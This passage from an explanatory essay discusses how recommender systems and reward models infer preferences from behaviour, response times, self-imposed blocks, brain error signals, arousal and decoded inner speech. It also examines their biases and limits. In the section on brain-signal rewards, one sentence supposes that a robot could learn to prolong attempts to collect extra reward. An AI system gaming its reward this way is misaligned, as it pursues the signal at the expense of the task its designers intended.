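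The second is harder to interpret. Rushing people did not increase their bias, yet the recommender trained on their choices was more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues point out that a recommender averages over people and films with similar features, which removes noise that can hide a small bias. Ranking also magnifies small differences, because a slightly lower predicted chance of a click can move a film down several places. These effects explain how a recommender could show a bias that is hard to see in the raw choices. They don't explain why the recommender trained on rushed choices was more biased, when those choices favoured people's own group slightly less. A chance pattern in the training data might be responsible.

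A third experiment showed how such a ranking affects later choices. New participants, all white men choosing in a rush, favoured their own group by 0.8 points when the films appeared in random order, and by about 4.3 points when a recommender trained on rushed choices set the order. A system that kept learning from these choices would treat the effect of its own ranking as a preference.

### The Facebook audits

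Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating somewhat more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on video calls while assistants recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person, and the assistants noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the study with 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

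| | Own-group lead in News Feed | Own-group lead in People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 places | None detected (a lead above 0.19 is unlikely) |
| India | 1.11 places | None detected (a lead above 0.84 is unlikely) |

The News Feed figures compare posts that users said they equally wanted to see. In the American data, a post ranked 1.69 places higher for each standard deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see it, so the effect of the poster sharing the user's race was about 70% as large. The users' own ratings hardly differed between the groups. Users may have hidden a bias out of politeness, but nobody told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed it.

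The audit cannot show that automatic behaviour caused the difference. News Feed ranks posts by existing friends, while People You May Know ranks potential friends, and outsiders do not know what data either system uses. News Feed may also favour close friends, who are often of the same race. The researchers found the same bias after excluding family members, but other friends also differ in closeness.

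The two comparisons also adjust for different things. The one for friend suggestions adjusts for how familiar users said each person was, not how much they wanted to add them. A user may know a former boss very well without wanting to add them. "None detected" therefore means that the suggestions did not detectably favour the user's own group among equally familiar people, not that they matched what users wanted.

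### Comparing more and less automatic behaviour

A platform could use differences between settings to correct its estimates of people's preferences. Agan and colleagues propose comparing two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, such as letting a video play and writing a comment. If videos of some type do much better on plays than on comments, the platform would attribute some of the plays to bias and extrapolate to what people would choose without bias.

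In the earlier formula, suppose the bias is 0.5 for plays and 0.2 for comments. An out-group post worth 1 then appears worth 0.5 based on plays and 0.8 based on comments. A straight line through these two points gives the correct value of 1 at zero bias, but if the builder wrongly believed the biases were 0.3 and 0.2, the line would give 1.4. Agan and colleagues suggest asking users how carefully they consider each behaviour. Their survey of 576 adults found large differences, but such answers only indicate which behaviour is more automatic and don't measure the size of the bias. People also comment for reasons unrelated to deliberation, such as anger.

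People don't always endorse the choices they make carefully. A smoker can compare brands for ten minutes and still wish they didn't smoke. People can also fully endorse a choice they make without thinking, such as putting on a favourite album every morning. Agan and colleagues call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience, and acknowledge that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. A setting that slows people down makes their reasons more likely to influence the choice, but those reasons may be bad, as Huck Finn's were.

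### Why a strong preference produces a fast choice

Psychologists often explain the speed of choices with the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the option they prefer, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts faster when they strongly prefer one option, so they choose sooner than when the options are nearly tied.

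Let r be the difference in value between options A and B, and let a be the threshold. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry rule again, with the threshold built into the scale. In the second, tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a threshold of 1 and time in arbitrary units, the model gives these values:

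| Difference in value (r) | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Between the bottom two rows, the share choosing A barely changes, but the decision time falls by almost a third. Response times are therefore most useful when people nearly always make the same choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of online shoppers who skip almost everything they see. A slow skip suggests the product was more tempting than one they skipped at once.

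Dividing one formula by the other gives a simple estimate of preference strength. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals r/a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis use this relation to train reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), and add a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated times. They prove that for simple reward models, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while their method's error grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in experiments, including one with preferences between AI-generated images. But they simulated all the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments could not show whether real people behave as the method assumes.

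*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger score gap between the chosen and rejected options when the choice was faster. Because it compares each person's times only with their own, reading quickly doesn't make someone's preferences look stronger. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary reward model's performance with 61–83% as much data.

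The ranking method did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it with real response times from 227 crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers. Response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. The workers also rated and justified their choices, and the time this took may have obscured how long they spent deciding. The method did improve a standard test score by three percentage points when the researchers ranked the comparisons by how much different workers agreed, so the problem was the response times, not the method.

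*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real response times. It deals with groups of people who want different things. Suppose three people mildly prefer A (r = 0.5) and one strongly prefers B (r = −3). About 55% of their choices will favour A, although the average difference in value, −0.375, favours B. A strong preference and an overwhelming one produce nearly the same votes, so response times are needed to detect that the average favours B, which they do because the fourth person chooses so fast.

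Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They measured how closely each estimate matched the group's average preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993–0.994, while the one using response times reached about 0.998. The improvement is real but small. The researchers also calculated the group's average from participants' own choices, so somebody who took the earlier payment on impulse and regretted it would still have counted as preferring it.

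*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to people unlike those in the training data. It proves that a model cannot always adapt to them from their choices alone, and that adding response times solves this problem if the drift-diffusion model holds.

### Strong or merely hasty?

These methods treat a fast choice as a sign of strong preference and give it more weight. Agan and colleagues' results suggest giving it less weight, because people who choose quickly are more likely to act on a bias they would disown. A builder who records that the viewer chose the clips in one second needs to know whether to give that choice more weight or less.

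The evidence that fast choices are automatic is weaker than it may seem, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) analysed choices by 41 people between $25 now and a larger sum later. In trials where the immediate money was especially attractive, people took 1.15 seconds on average to choose it and 1.26 seconds to choose to wait, which could suggest that taking the money is impulsive and waiting is deliberate. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. Impatient people were slow when they chose to wait, and patient people were slow when they chose the money. The same pattern appeared in a game where 25 people divided money between themselves and someone else.

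*Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a commentary on that paper, describes thinking as intuitive when a stimulus alone triggers it, and as deliberate when it uses working memory and can override the first response. Neither description mentions speed. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the field, adds that the faster of two choices may still be slow enough to involve deliberation.

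However, Krajbich and colleagues do not show that a strong preference is an endorsed one. They estimated preference strength from the same choices, so a craving that made the immediate money more attractive would have counted as part of the preference. They also accept that time pressure could worsen people's biases. The two readings can both be right, because a fast choice can reflect a strong pull that the person does not endorse. A fast choice can also come from a weak pull, if the person is too tired or distracted to gather much evidence.

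Suppose the late-night viewer makes 100 choices during the day and 100 after midnight. Each choice takes them four seconds during the day and one second at night, not counting the time needed to see the options. Choosing clips counts as +1 and choosing the lesson counts as −1.

| | Clips chosen | Average choice | Average time | Estimated strength (choice ÷ time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30 of 100 | −0.4 | 4 seconds | −0.10 |
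| Night | 60 of 100 | +0.2 | 1 second | +0.20 |
| Average of day and night | 90 of 200 | −0.1 | – | +0.05 |

Judged by choices alone, the viewer prefers the lesson overall. A reward model that estimated preference strength separately for day and night and then averaged the two would rank the clips higher, because it would treat quick choices at night as strong preferences. Dividing the overall average choice by the overall average time would instead give −0.04 and rank the lesson higher, so the ranking also depends on how the builder combines the data.

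In this case, the builder can find the mistake, because the share of clips and the decision time together determine both the pull and the threshold. By the formulas above, the pull towards the lesson during the day (0.21) is almost equal to the pull towards the clips at night (0.20). But the threshold falls from 2.06 to 1.01, so the viewer chooses on about half as much evidence at night. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* notes that people with a lower threshold choose faster and less consistently. Its estimate is r/a, like the one in the table, so halving the threshold doubles the apparent strength. Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

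Estimating the threshold does not help if the viewer has a real craving. Suppose they pick the clips 80 times out of 100 at night, again taking one second per choice. The pull is now 0.64, three times as strong as the daytime pull towards the lesson, and the threshold is still about 1. The model would correctly show that the viewer strongly wants the clips at that moment. But a builder who treated this as a measure of endorsement would let one night of craving outweigh three days of mild but considered preference for the lesson, as the fourth person outweighed the other three in the example of mixed preferences.

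### Giving people more time

A builder can learn more by varying how long people have to choose. On a random half of nights, the app could wait ten seconds before accepting a choice. If the clips' pull on the viewer stayed the same and the viewer only gathered more evidence, the drift-diffusion model predicts that they would pick the clips at least as often as on other nights, because a higher threshold makes choices more consistent. A fall from 80% to 55% would mean that the pull had weakened during the wait, as one would expect of an impulse.

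The builder should choose the nights for the pause at random. Comparing times when the viewer happened to be slow with times when they were fast would mostly compare hard choices with easy ones, which is the mistake Krajbich and colleagues describe. The builder should also count the nights when the viewer leaves during the pause, since otherwise the viewers remaining in the data would be those who wanted the clips most. A pause may even strengthen a temptation if the viewer spends it looking at thumbnails.

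Personal baselines, like those in Kaufmann and colleagues' method, help to interpret response times. But comparing people only with themselves may not be enough. In the viewer's example, ranking all the choices by speed would put nearly every midnight choice above every daytime one. A builder should compare choices that the same person made at similar hours, on the same device, and between options that take equally long to read.

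The app could also offer the same choice again a minute later. Someone who picks the clips in one second and sticks with them a minute later has given better evidence of wanting them than someone who switches. But this only shows that the preference lasted a minute, and a craving can last all evening. The viewer may also switch because being asked twice suggests that the first answer was wrong, so the builder should ask again just as often when the viewer picks the lesson.

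### Hesitating and backing out

In the drift-diffusion model, a long pause means only that the options are close in value, so hesitation alone does not show inner conflict. A person may pause between two things they only weakly want, or between a strong desire for sleep and a similarly strong desire for another clip, and only the second case involves a temptation.

The largest study of hesitation in recommender systems suggests that people often pause because they lack information or doubt what they are shown, rather than because they are struggling with temptation. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of a large Chinese community for software developers. Of the 5,556 valid respondents, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. About two-thirds said they hesitated when they lacked information or doubted its quality,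 and a similar share questioned whether content was authentic when they saw that it was an advertisement.

Zou and colleagues also studied what they call tolerance, where someone opens a recommendation out of curiosity, carries on for a while and realises they don't want it. On a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users, they relabelled any click after which the user watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. One version of the recommender treated these clicks as negative and another as weakly positive. In week-long trials with groups of 80,000 users, the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%, while viewing time fell.

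This is an easy way to stop counting every click as approval, and the fall in viewing time suggests that the platform wasted less of people's time. But the method detects disappointment rather than regret. The late-night viewer who watches clip after clip to the end would produce only positive labels. Because the rule compares users with their own average, it would also label some videos as wanted for someone who wished they had never opened the app. People can also return out of habit, so the increase in return visits does not show whether they endorsed what they watched.

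Hesitation before a worthwhile activity is especially easy to misread. If the viewer opens the lesson, closes it and opens it again ten minutes later, they may value it but be struggling to start, as people in Wenzel and colleagues' study often were. An app might instead infer that they are not interested. If the hesitation disappears when the app offers a five-minute version, the effort was probably the obstacle.

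Undoing an action is usually more informative than hesitating over it. A shopper who cancels an order or a viewer who removes a "like" has acted on an impulse and then judged that they should not have. The delay also matters, because someone who removes a "like" within two seconds has probably touched the wrong button, while someone who cancels an order the next morning has had time to reconsider.

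Still, people undo things for other reasons. They may delete a video from their history because a relative shares the account, or cancel an order because they found a better price. They may also be trying to influence the algorithm. In Zou and colleagues' survey, 43% complained that incidental behaviour had seriously affected their recommendations, so a person might remove a clip they enjoyed to avoid being shown many more like it. And when undoing a choice would achieve nothing, leaving it in place is little evidence that the person endorses it. Unlike a shopper who can return a jacket, a viewer can't get back two hours spent on clips.

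### Blocking an app and choosing in advance

People sometimes restrict what they can do later. A viewer might block a video app from midnight, delete it during exams, or schedule the next day's lesson to open automatically. If they simply liked watching clips and expected to keep liking them, they would have no reason to set up a block, since it could only remove something they wanted. Setting one up is therefore better evidence of a conflict than a pause or a quick tap.

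The trouble a person takes also indicates how much they care. In the earlier example of the viewer who gives in at night, at ten in the evening the viewer values sleep 0.2 more than the clips, so they would accept up to 0.2 worth of trouble to make sure they sleep. By midnight, they value the clips 0.1 more than sleep, so they would accept up to 0.1 worth of trouble to remove a block on the app. The builder would learn little from a block that takes one tap to set and one tap to remove, and it probably wouldn't keep the viewer off the app. If removing the block takes more than 0.1 worth of trouble, the viewer will leave it in place. If setting it takes 0.15 worth of trouble and the viewer still does it, the builder learns that at ten o'clock they valued sleep at least 0.15 more than the clips.

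The builder learns how the viewer felt at ten o'clock, but the viewer's judgement then is not always the better one. The viewer may have set the block before learning that a friend would be calling on the app, or after reading an alarming article about screens. Illness or stigma can also lead people to restrict themselves, as when a person with anorexia locks away food or a gay man ashamed of his attraction to men deletes a dating app.

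Self-restraint can come from fear rather than desire. The new parent might lock away the kitchen knives or refuse to be alone with the baby at bath time, which looks like a precaution against temptation. A system that assumed people restrain themselves only from doing what they want to do would infer a desire to harm the child, and it would infer a stronger desire with each precaution the parent took.

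A block is also an imprecise signal of what someone wants. The viewer who blocks the app after midnight may be happy to watch clips at lunch, or may object only to autoplay, notifications or one kind of video. Someone else may block it because an employer or a partner insisted. A builder can reduce this ambiguity by offering separate controls for hours, features and topics, and by letting people set them privately.

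The absence of a block is harder to interpret than a block. Like the grocery shoppers in Sadoff and colleagues' study who declined to commit, people without a block may want the freedom to indulge or may not foresee the temptation. Others may already keep their phone in another room overnight, which the app can't detect.

Repeated decisions are better evidence than a single block. The app could let the block expire every two weeks and ask the viewer, in the afternoon, whether to renew it, with neither answer preselected. Someone who renews it five times, after evenings with and without clips, has reconsidered the block knowing its effects. If a viewer instead sets it on Sunday, removes it on Monday night and sets it again on Tuesday, they are clearly in conflict, but the app would still have to ask which decision they endorse, and why.

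## Reading signals from the brain and body

Besides actions such as blocking an app, cancelling an order or pausing over a thumbnail, researchers can record what happens in a person's brain and body while they only watch or think. These signals take no effort to give and are hard to fake, so they may seem to show more directly what a person really wants. Some researchers have already used one of them, the brain's response to a perceived mistake, to train robots.

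### How a robot learns from error signals

The robot-arm experiment in Kim's master's thesis also appears in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025). The simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting the groceries in its way. The brain recordings came from an older dataset of 12 people who wore 32-electrode caps while watching a real robot that sometimes made mistakes.

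The researchers filtered the recordings to keep slow waves, between 1 and 20 cycles per second, and cut them into two-second pieces lined up with the moment the person saw what the robot did. At 256 samples per second from 32 electrodes, each piece contains about 16,000 numbers. A small neural network, called a decoder, learned to turn these numbers into a probability, p, that the person had just seen an error. For each person, the researchers used a decoder trained on the other eleven people's recordings. These decoders were right 70–90% of the time for most people.

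In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when the researchers added the brain-signal reward, 1 − p, to rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions. It never succeeded with those rewards and penalties alone, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed hand-built reward. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based and hand-built rewards comparable, though 15 percentage points is a sizeable gap.

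In a November paper, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a slightly different formula:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The weight, α, determines how much the brain signal affects the reward. With α = 0.3, a 90% chance of an error lowers the arm's reward by 0.12, and a 10% chance raises it by 0.12. If the decoder puts the chance of an error at 50% (p = 0.5), the signal has no effect. Under the July formula, even a near-certain error adds a small reward. This makes no difference when every attempt lasts equally long, as in the July experiment, but if attempts could end early, a robot might learn to prolong them to collect more reward.

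| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight worked best. At 0.5 the arm became so cautious that it hit very little and rarely finished. In the July experiment, however, the highest of three weights, 0.7, gave the best results, so a builder can't take a good weight from either paper. In the November results, the standard deviation of every success rate was larger than the rate itself, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

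A bigger problem is that none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. The July paper describes the playback of their recordings as time-aligned, and the November paper describes feeding them in one after another, but neither explains how the researchers matched recordings of people watching one robot to the movements of another. If they played an error recording whenever the arm did something they considered wrong, the arm was learning the researchers' rule from a noisy signal. If the playback ignored what the arm did, the brain signal was unrelated to the arm's movements, and the improvement must have come from something else, such as more varied exploration. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a robot can learn despite a noisy reward, but much weaker evidence that it can learn what a live observer prefers.

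### What an error signal means

An error-related potential indicates that something looked wrong to the person at that moment, which may be all a builder needs to know when a robot arm reaches for a cereal box.

The late-night viewer is a harder case. Suppose they schedule a lesson for midnight and then forget about it. The decoder might output an 80% chance of an error when the lesson opens, compared with 10% when the usual clips open. The July formula would give the lesson 0.2 and the clips 0.9, so the app would learn to cancel a plan that the viewer had made deliberately. The signal might also fade after a week of midnight lessons simply because the viewer had come to expect them, so an app that learned from surprise would mostly learn the viewer's habits.

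Two seconds is also too short for anyone to reconsider how they spend their evenings. In Frankfurt's terms, the viewer may want their desire to study to determine what they do, and still be startled when it does.

Even as a detector of surprise, a decoder is less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose one action in ten is an error, and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions. Out of 100 actions, it would flag 8 of the 10 errors and 18 of the 90 correct actions, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A robot can average out these mistakes over thousands of attempts, but an app can't if it reacts to each alarm.

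### Do error responses predict self-control?

Giving in to a temptation is a mistake by the person's own standards, so the brain's response to mistakes might reveal something about it. Psychologists have tested a related idea using the error-related negativity, a dip in voltage near the front and centre of the scalp that peaks within about a tenth of a second of making an error. If this dip alerts people that they are straying from their goals, those with a larger dip should give in less often.

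Overmeyer, Berghäuser and colleagues (2021), in *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life*, studied 131 adults in Dresden. For a week, the participants reported their desires by phone up to eight times a day, much as in Hofmann and colleagues' study. Afterwards, in the laboratory, they pressed a button to show which way the middle arrow in a column of five pointed. People often get this wrong when the other four arrows point in the opposite direction.

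On average, people reported acting on a conflicting desire in 15% of the questionnaires they answered. Those with a larger error response did so less often, but the response accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people, a correlation of about 0.2. Guessing from the error response which of two people gave in more often would therefore be right about 56% of the time.

Even this may be an overestimate. Overmeyer and colleagues gave their statistical model 4,025 measurements per person, one for each combination of electrode and time point, and the model kept only those that helped. It kept four, all from one electrode at the front of the scalp, 62–68 milliseconds after an error, which fits the theory. But when the researchers ran the same analysis on correct responses, the model kept four measurements from the back of the head, taken before the person had pressed anything, and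 these accounted for 3% of the variation. The researchers treat the different location as evidence that the effect is specific to errors. It could also mean that a model given thousands of measurements can find a few that account for 3 or 4% of almost anything.

Saunders, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2022), in *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict*, ran a larger study and registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. They recruited 201 people, recorded their brain responses, tracked their desires for a week, and asked about progress on their personal goals one, three and six months later.

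The size of the error response had almost no correlation with how often people acted on their desires (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.15). Its correlations with progress on goals were 0.06 to 0.08, which could easily be chance. The conclusions were the same when the analysis included only desires that conflicted with goals. The brain measure was reliable, so noise in the recordings does not explain the result. A self-control questionnaire predicted later progress better, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.28, although the three-month result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Saunders and colleagues had argued in earlier work that the error response reflects self-regulation, which makes their negative result more convincing.

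The Dresden group then extended its sample to 221 people, including some from the 2021 study. In *The association between the error-related negativity and self-control* (Overmeyer, Kräplin and colleagues, 2026), the error response no longer had a clear overall link with acting on desires (p = 0.258). The link appeared only when the researchers accounted for impulsivity and compulsivity. Among people low in both traits, a larger error response went with acting on fewer desires, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.45). Among people high in both, there was no sign of a link.

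Overmeyer and colleagues conclude that the two traits act together to weaken the link. Their estimates suggest that compulsivity accounts for most of the weakening. Among people low in impulsivity, the link fell from 0.23 to 0.03 as compulsivity rose, but among people low in compulsivity, it fell only from 0.23 to 0.21 as impulsivity rose. The model included a term for how the two traits jointly change the link but no terms for how each changes it separately, so it can't settle whether the weakening depends on both traits or mostly on compulsivity.

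The two Dresden studies share participants, so the three papers provide two independent samples. One showed a small effect that mostly disappeared when the sample grew, and the other showed no effect. A correlation of 0.1 could still exist, but it would be almost useless to someone building a preference-learning system.

All three studies also compare different people, whereas a preference-learning system needs to compare moments in one person's life. None of them took electrode recordings while participants were giving in to a temptation. Saunders and colleagues point out that within one person, a larger response to a particular error is associated with more caution on the next trial, and they suggest combining portable recorders with questionnaires during the day. This would be a much better test for the viewer's case. Even if it worked, it would only detect conflict, and people can be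 wrong about which side of a conflict they should be on. In Saunders and colleagues' data, people who acted on their desires more often reported slightly more progress on their goals at one and three months.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to have larger error responses than other people, yet they often struggle with self-control, for example by checking the stove again and again. In the 2026 study, people who scored higher on compulsivity acted on more conflicting desires. A large error response in the new parent may therefore mean only that the parent's brain reacts strongly to errors in general.

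### Why arousal does not settle what a person wants

Pulse, sweat and breathing are easier to measure than brain waves, and many watches record some of them. But fear and desire both raise the heart rate and make people sweat, so neither change shows which one a person is feeling.

Sexual arousal is an unusually good test of whether a more specific bodily signal would do better, because researchers can measure blood flow in the genitals and ask people how aroused they feel. A meta-analysis of 132 laboratory studies from 1969 to 2007, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men, found that the correlation between genital response and reported arousal was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. At those correlations, when one of two responses is physically stronger, the person also reports more arousal about 73% of the time for men and 58% for women, compared with 50% by chance.

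Part of the difference between men and women may come from the experiments' methods, since agreement depended on how varied the sexual material was and when people rated their arousal. Later studies disagree about the size of the gap. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* found correlations of 0.43 for women attracted to men and 0.57 for men attracted to women. *Disgust versus Lust* found a correlation of only 0.15 among women who had not first seen anything frightening or disgusting. That estimate comes from 33 people, so it is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one.

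Both self-reports and physical responses can mislead about what people want. Women who feel guilty about sex, for instance, are more reluctant to say they are aroused. But some women have a genital response without feeling aroused at all, and experimenters have increased men's erections without changing how aroused the men said they were. In *Breath chemical markers of sexual arousal in humans*, women reported slightly more sexual arousal after a sports clip than after a frightening one, while their genital responses to the two clips did not differ significantly. A physical response to a sexual scene is therefore poor evidence of a wish to take part in it, and a physical response to sexual contact is not consent.

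Fear can also add to the response. *Association between Psychopathological Dimensions and Sexual Functioning/Sexual Arousal in Young Adults* cites evidence that moderate anxiety may increase sexual arousal in healthy people. Someone who dreads an unwanted sexual thought about a colleague and anxiously checks their body for a reaction might help cause that reaction.

Even when a bodily response shows that a person feels an attraction, it doesn't show whether they endorse it. One of the 132 studies, from 1969, measured the genital responses of 37 gay men after aversion therapy, a treatment meant to rid them of their attraction to men. Their doctors were using these measurements to help remove desires that many gay people later came to accept.

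Suppose the new parent's watch detects a jump in pulse after 70% of horrifying thoughts and 70% of thrilling ones. When the watch detects a jump, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the parent welcomes the thought by 0.70/0.70 = 1, so the jump provides no evidence either way. If 80% of thrilling thoughts caused a jump, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.14, for example from 1 to 1,000 to 1.14 to 1,000. A more precise watch would not help, because both kinds of thought produce the same reaction.

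The jump does show that something happened, but if the watch displayed a message such as "We noticed a strong reaction. What were you thinking about?", it would draw the parent's attention to the thought they are trying to let go.

### Decoding words that a person only thinks

The signals described so far measure surprise or arousal only crudely. Electrodes inside the brain can pick up far more, including words. A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, and some paralysed people now use one to speak. They usually have to try to say each word, which is tiring. Imagining the words would be easier, but decoding imagined words could also expose thoughts they never meant to share.

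*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, and one had had a stroke. Three of the four could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them. The other could move only his eyes.

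The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity each time, but the pattern was weaker when the person only imagined the word. One participant's decoder identified 98% of the words she tried to say and 73% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would have been right 14% of the time. Another participant's decoder was better at recognising words she heard (92%) than words she tried to say (80%).

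Whole sentences were harder to decode. When three of the participants imagined sentences built from a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. For the two of them who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined sentences better than chance, so a device built to decode attempted speech might also reveal imagined speech.

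The researchers had asked people to imagine these words. To test whether they could also detect words nobody had asked for, they gave one participant three arrows to memorise and then reproduce with a joystick. People often remember such a sequence by silently repeating something like "up, right, up". While she was waiting to move, the decoder could identify the arrows at all three positions from activity in a speech area. It could not when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised a drawing instead, even though her hand made similar movements. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

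When the researchers asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. It could pick up a few words that someone was deliberately rehearsing, but not a train of thought.

### Telling trying from imagining

If imagined and attempted words share a pattern, a device needs another signal to tell them apart. Kunz and colleagues found one by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within the same session. Electrode recordings drift over time, so a difference between separate sessions could have come from drift alone.

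They averaged the activity over all the attempted words and over all the imagined words, and took the difference:

motor-intent direction = average(attempted) − average(imagined)

Brain activity at any moment can be recorded as a list of numbers, one or more for each electrode, and treated as a point in space. How far the point lies along the motor-intent direction indicates whether the person is trying to speak. Its position in other directions indicates which word they have in mind. When the researchers removed the motor-intent direction from the data, the decoder identified words about as well as before but more often confused trying to say a word with imagining it. The direction was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, for whom trying and imagining look identical from the outside.

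The researchers then trained a decoder on both kinds of speech, labeling attempted sentences with their sequence of sounds and imagined sentences as silence. The decoder learned to ignore imagined speech almost completely and still decoded attempted speech about as well as before. So far, the researchers have tested this only on recordings, not with a person using the device live.

This solution doesn't work for someone who wants to communicate by imagining words, because the words they mean to share and the words they don't are both imagined. For that case, Kunz and colleagues tested a device that began decoding only after it detected the participant silently saying a keyword phrase. In live tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether she had thought the keyword 98.75% of the time.

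That figure matches one mistake in 80 attempts, and the confidence interval runs from 93% to almost 100%. At the lower end, the device would make about seven mistakes in 100 attempts, either staying locked when the user wanted to speak or unlocking when they did not. Trying not to think of the keyword could also bring it to mind. Once the device is unlocked, the keyword offers no protection against an unwanted thought that interrupts a sentence, because the user imagines that thought just as they imagine the rest of the sentence.

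### Looking without choosing, and stopping in time

Designers of eye-controlled computers faced a similar problem. If a computer selects whatever the user looks at, the user can't look around without selecting things by accident. In 1990 the computer scientist Robert Jacob called this the "Midas touch" problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food.

One common solution is to select an item only after the user has looked at it for a set time. Another is to have the user point with their eyes and choose with a button. Like the keyword or the motor-intent direction, the button adds a second signal that people rarely give by accident.

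A time limit is less suitable for finding out what somebody wants. It assumes that a long look is deliberate, but a tempting thumbnail can hold a viewer's gaze against their better judgement, and the new parent may be too frightened of a kitchen knife to look away. Requiring a longer look would filter out passing glances, so a larger share of the remaining looks would be driven by craving and fear.

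The same issue arises with movements, which a person can still cancel after the brain has begun to prepare them. In 2016 the neuroscientist Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues asked volunteers to press a pedal whenever they liked while a light was green. A computer monitored their brain waves for the readiness potential, a slow build-up of activity before a voluntary movement, and turned the light red when it detected one. The volunteers then had to try not to press.

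Participants could usually cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. After that it was too late to avoid starting, though they could sometimes stop before the pedal went down. A device that acted on the first sign of preparation would therefore carry out movements that people could still have cancelled.

The experiment shows that preparing to act is not yet a final decision, but it does not show that people endorse the movements they fail to stop. The volunteers stopped because a light turned red in a game, and a fifth of a second gave them no time to reconsider pressing the pedal. The viewer whose thumb is already moving towards the next clip could perhaps stop if the screen went red, but letting the thumb continue is hardly a considered choice.

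### Meaning to do something and endorsing it

The motor-intent decoder, the keyword, the eye-tracking button and the chance to cancel all help a device detect whether the person meant to produce an output. Meaning to produce an output is different from endorsing it, as four messages from someone using a speech device illustrate.

| | The person endorses it | The person does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
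| They mean to say it | A considered answer to a doctor | An insult they regret within the hour |
| They do not mean to say it | A kind remark they are still composing | An intrusive thought |

A good decoder can separate what a person is trying to say from thoughts they aren't trying to voice. This is especially valuable for people with intrusive thoughts, who could use the device without fear of broadcasting them. But its output doesn't show whether a person endorses what they are trying to say. Someone who says an insult they don't endorse has the same motor intent as someone answering a doctor. Similarly, Frankfurt's unwilling addict intends to take the drug, even though he doesn't endorse his desire for it.

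A builder can also make the opposite mistake of treating silence as rejection. Someone may think of a kind remark but be too shy or tired to say it, and a system that learned only from completed speech would infer that they didn't care. Discarding unspoken thoughts protects the user's privacy but provides no evidence about what the user values.

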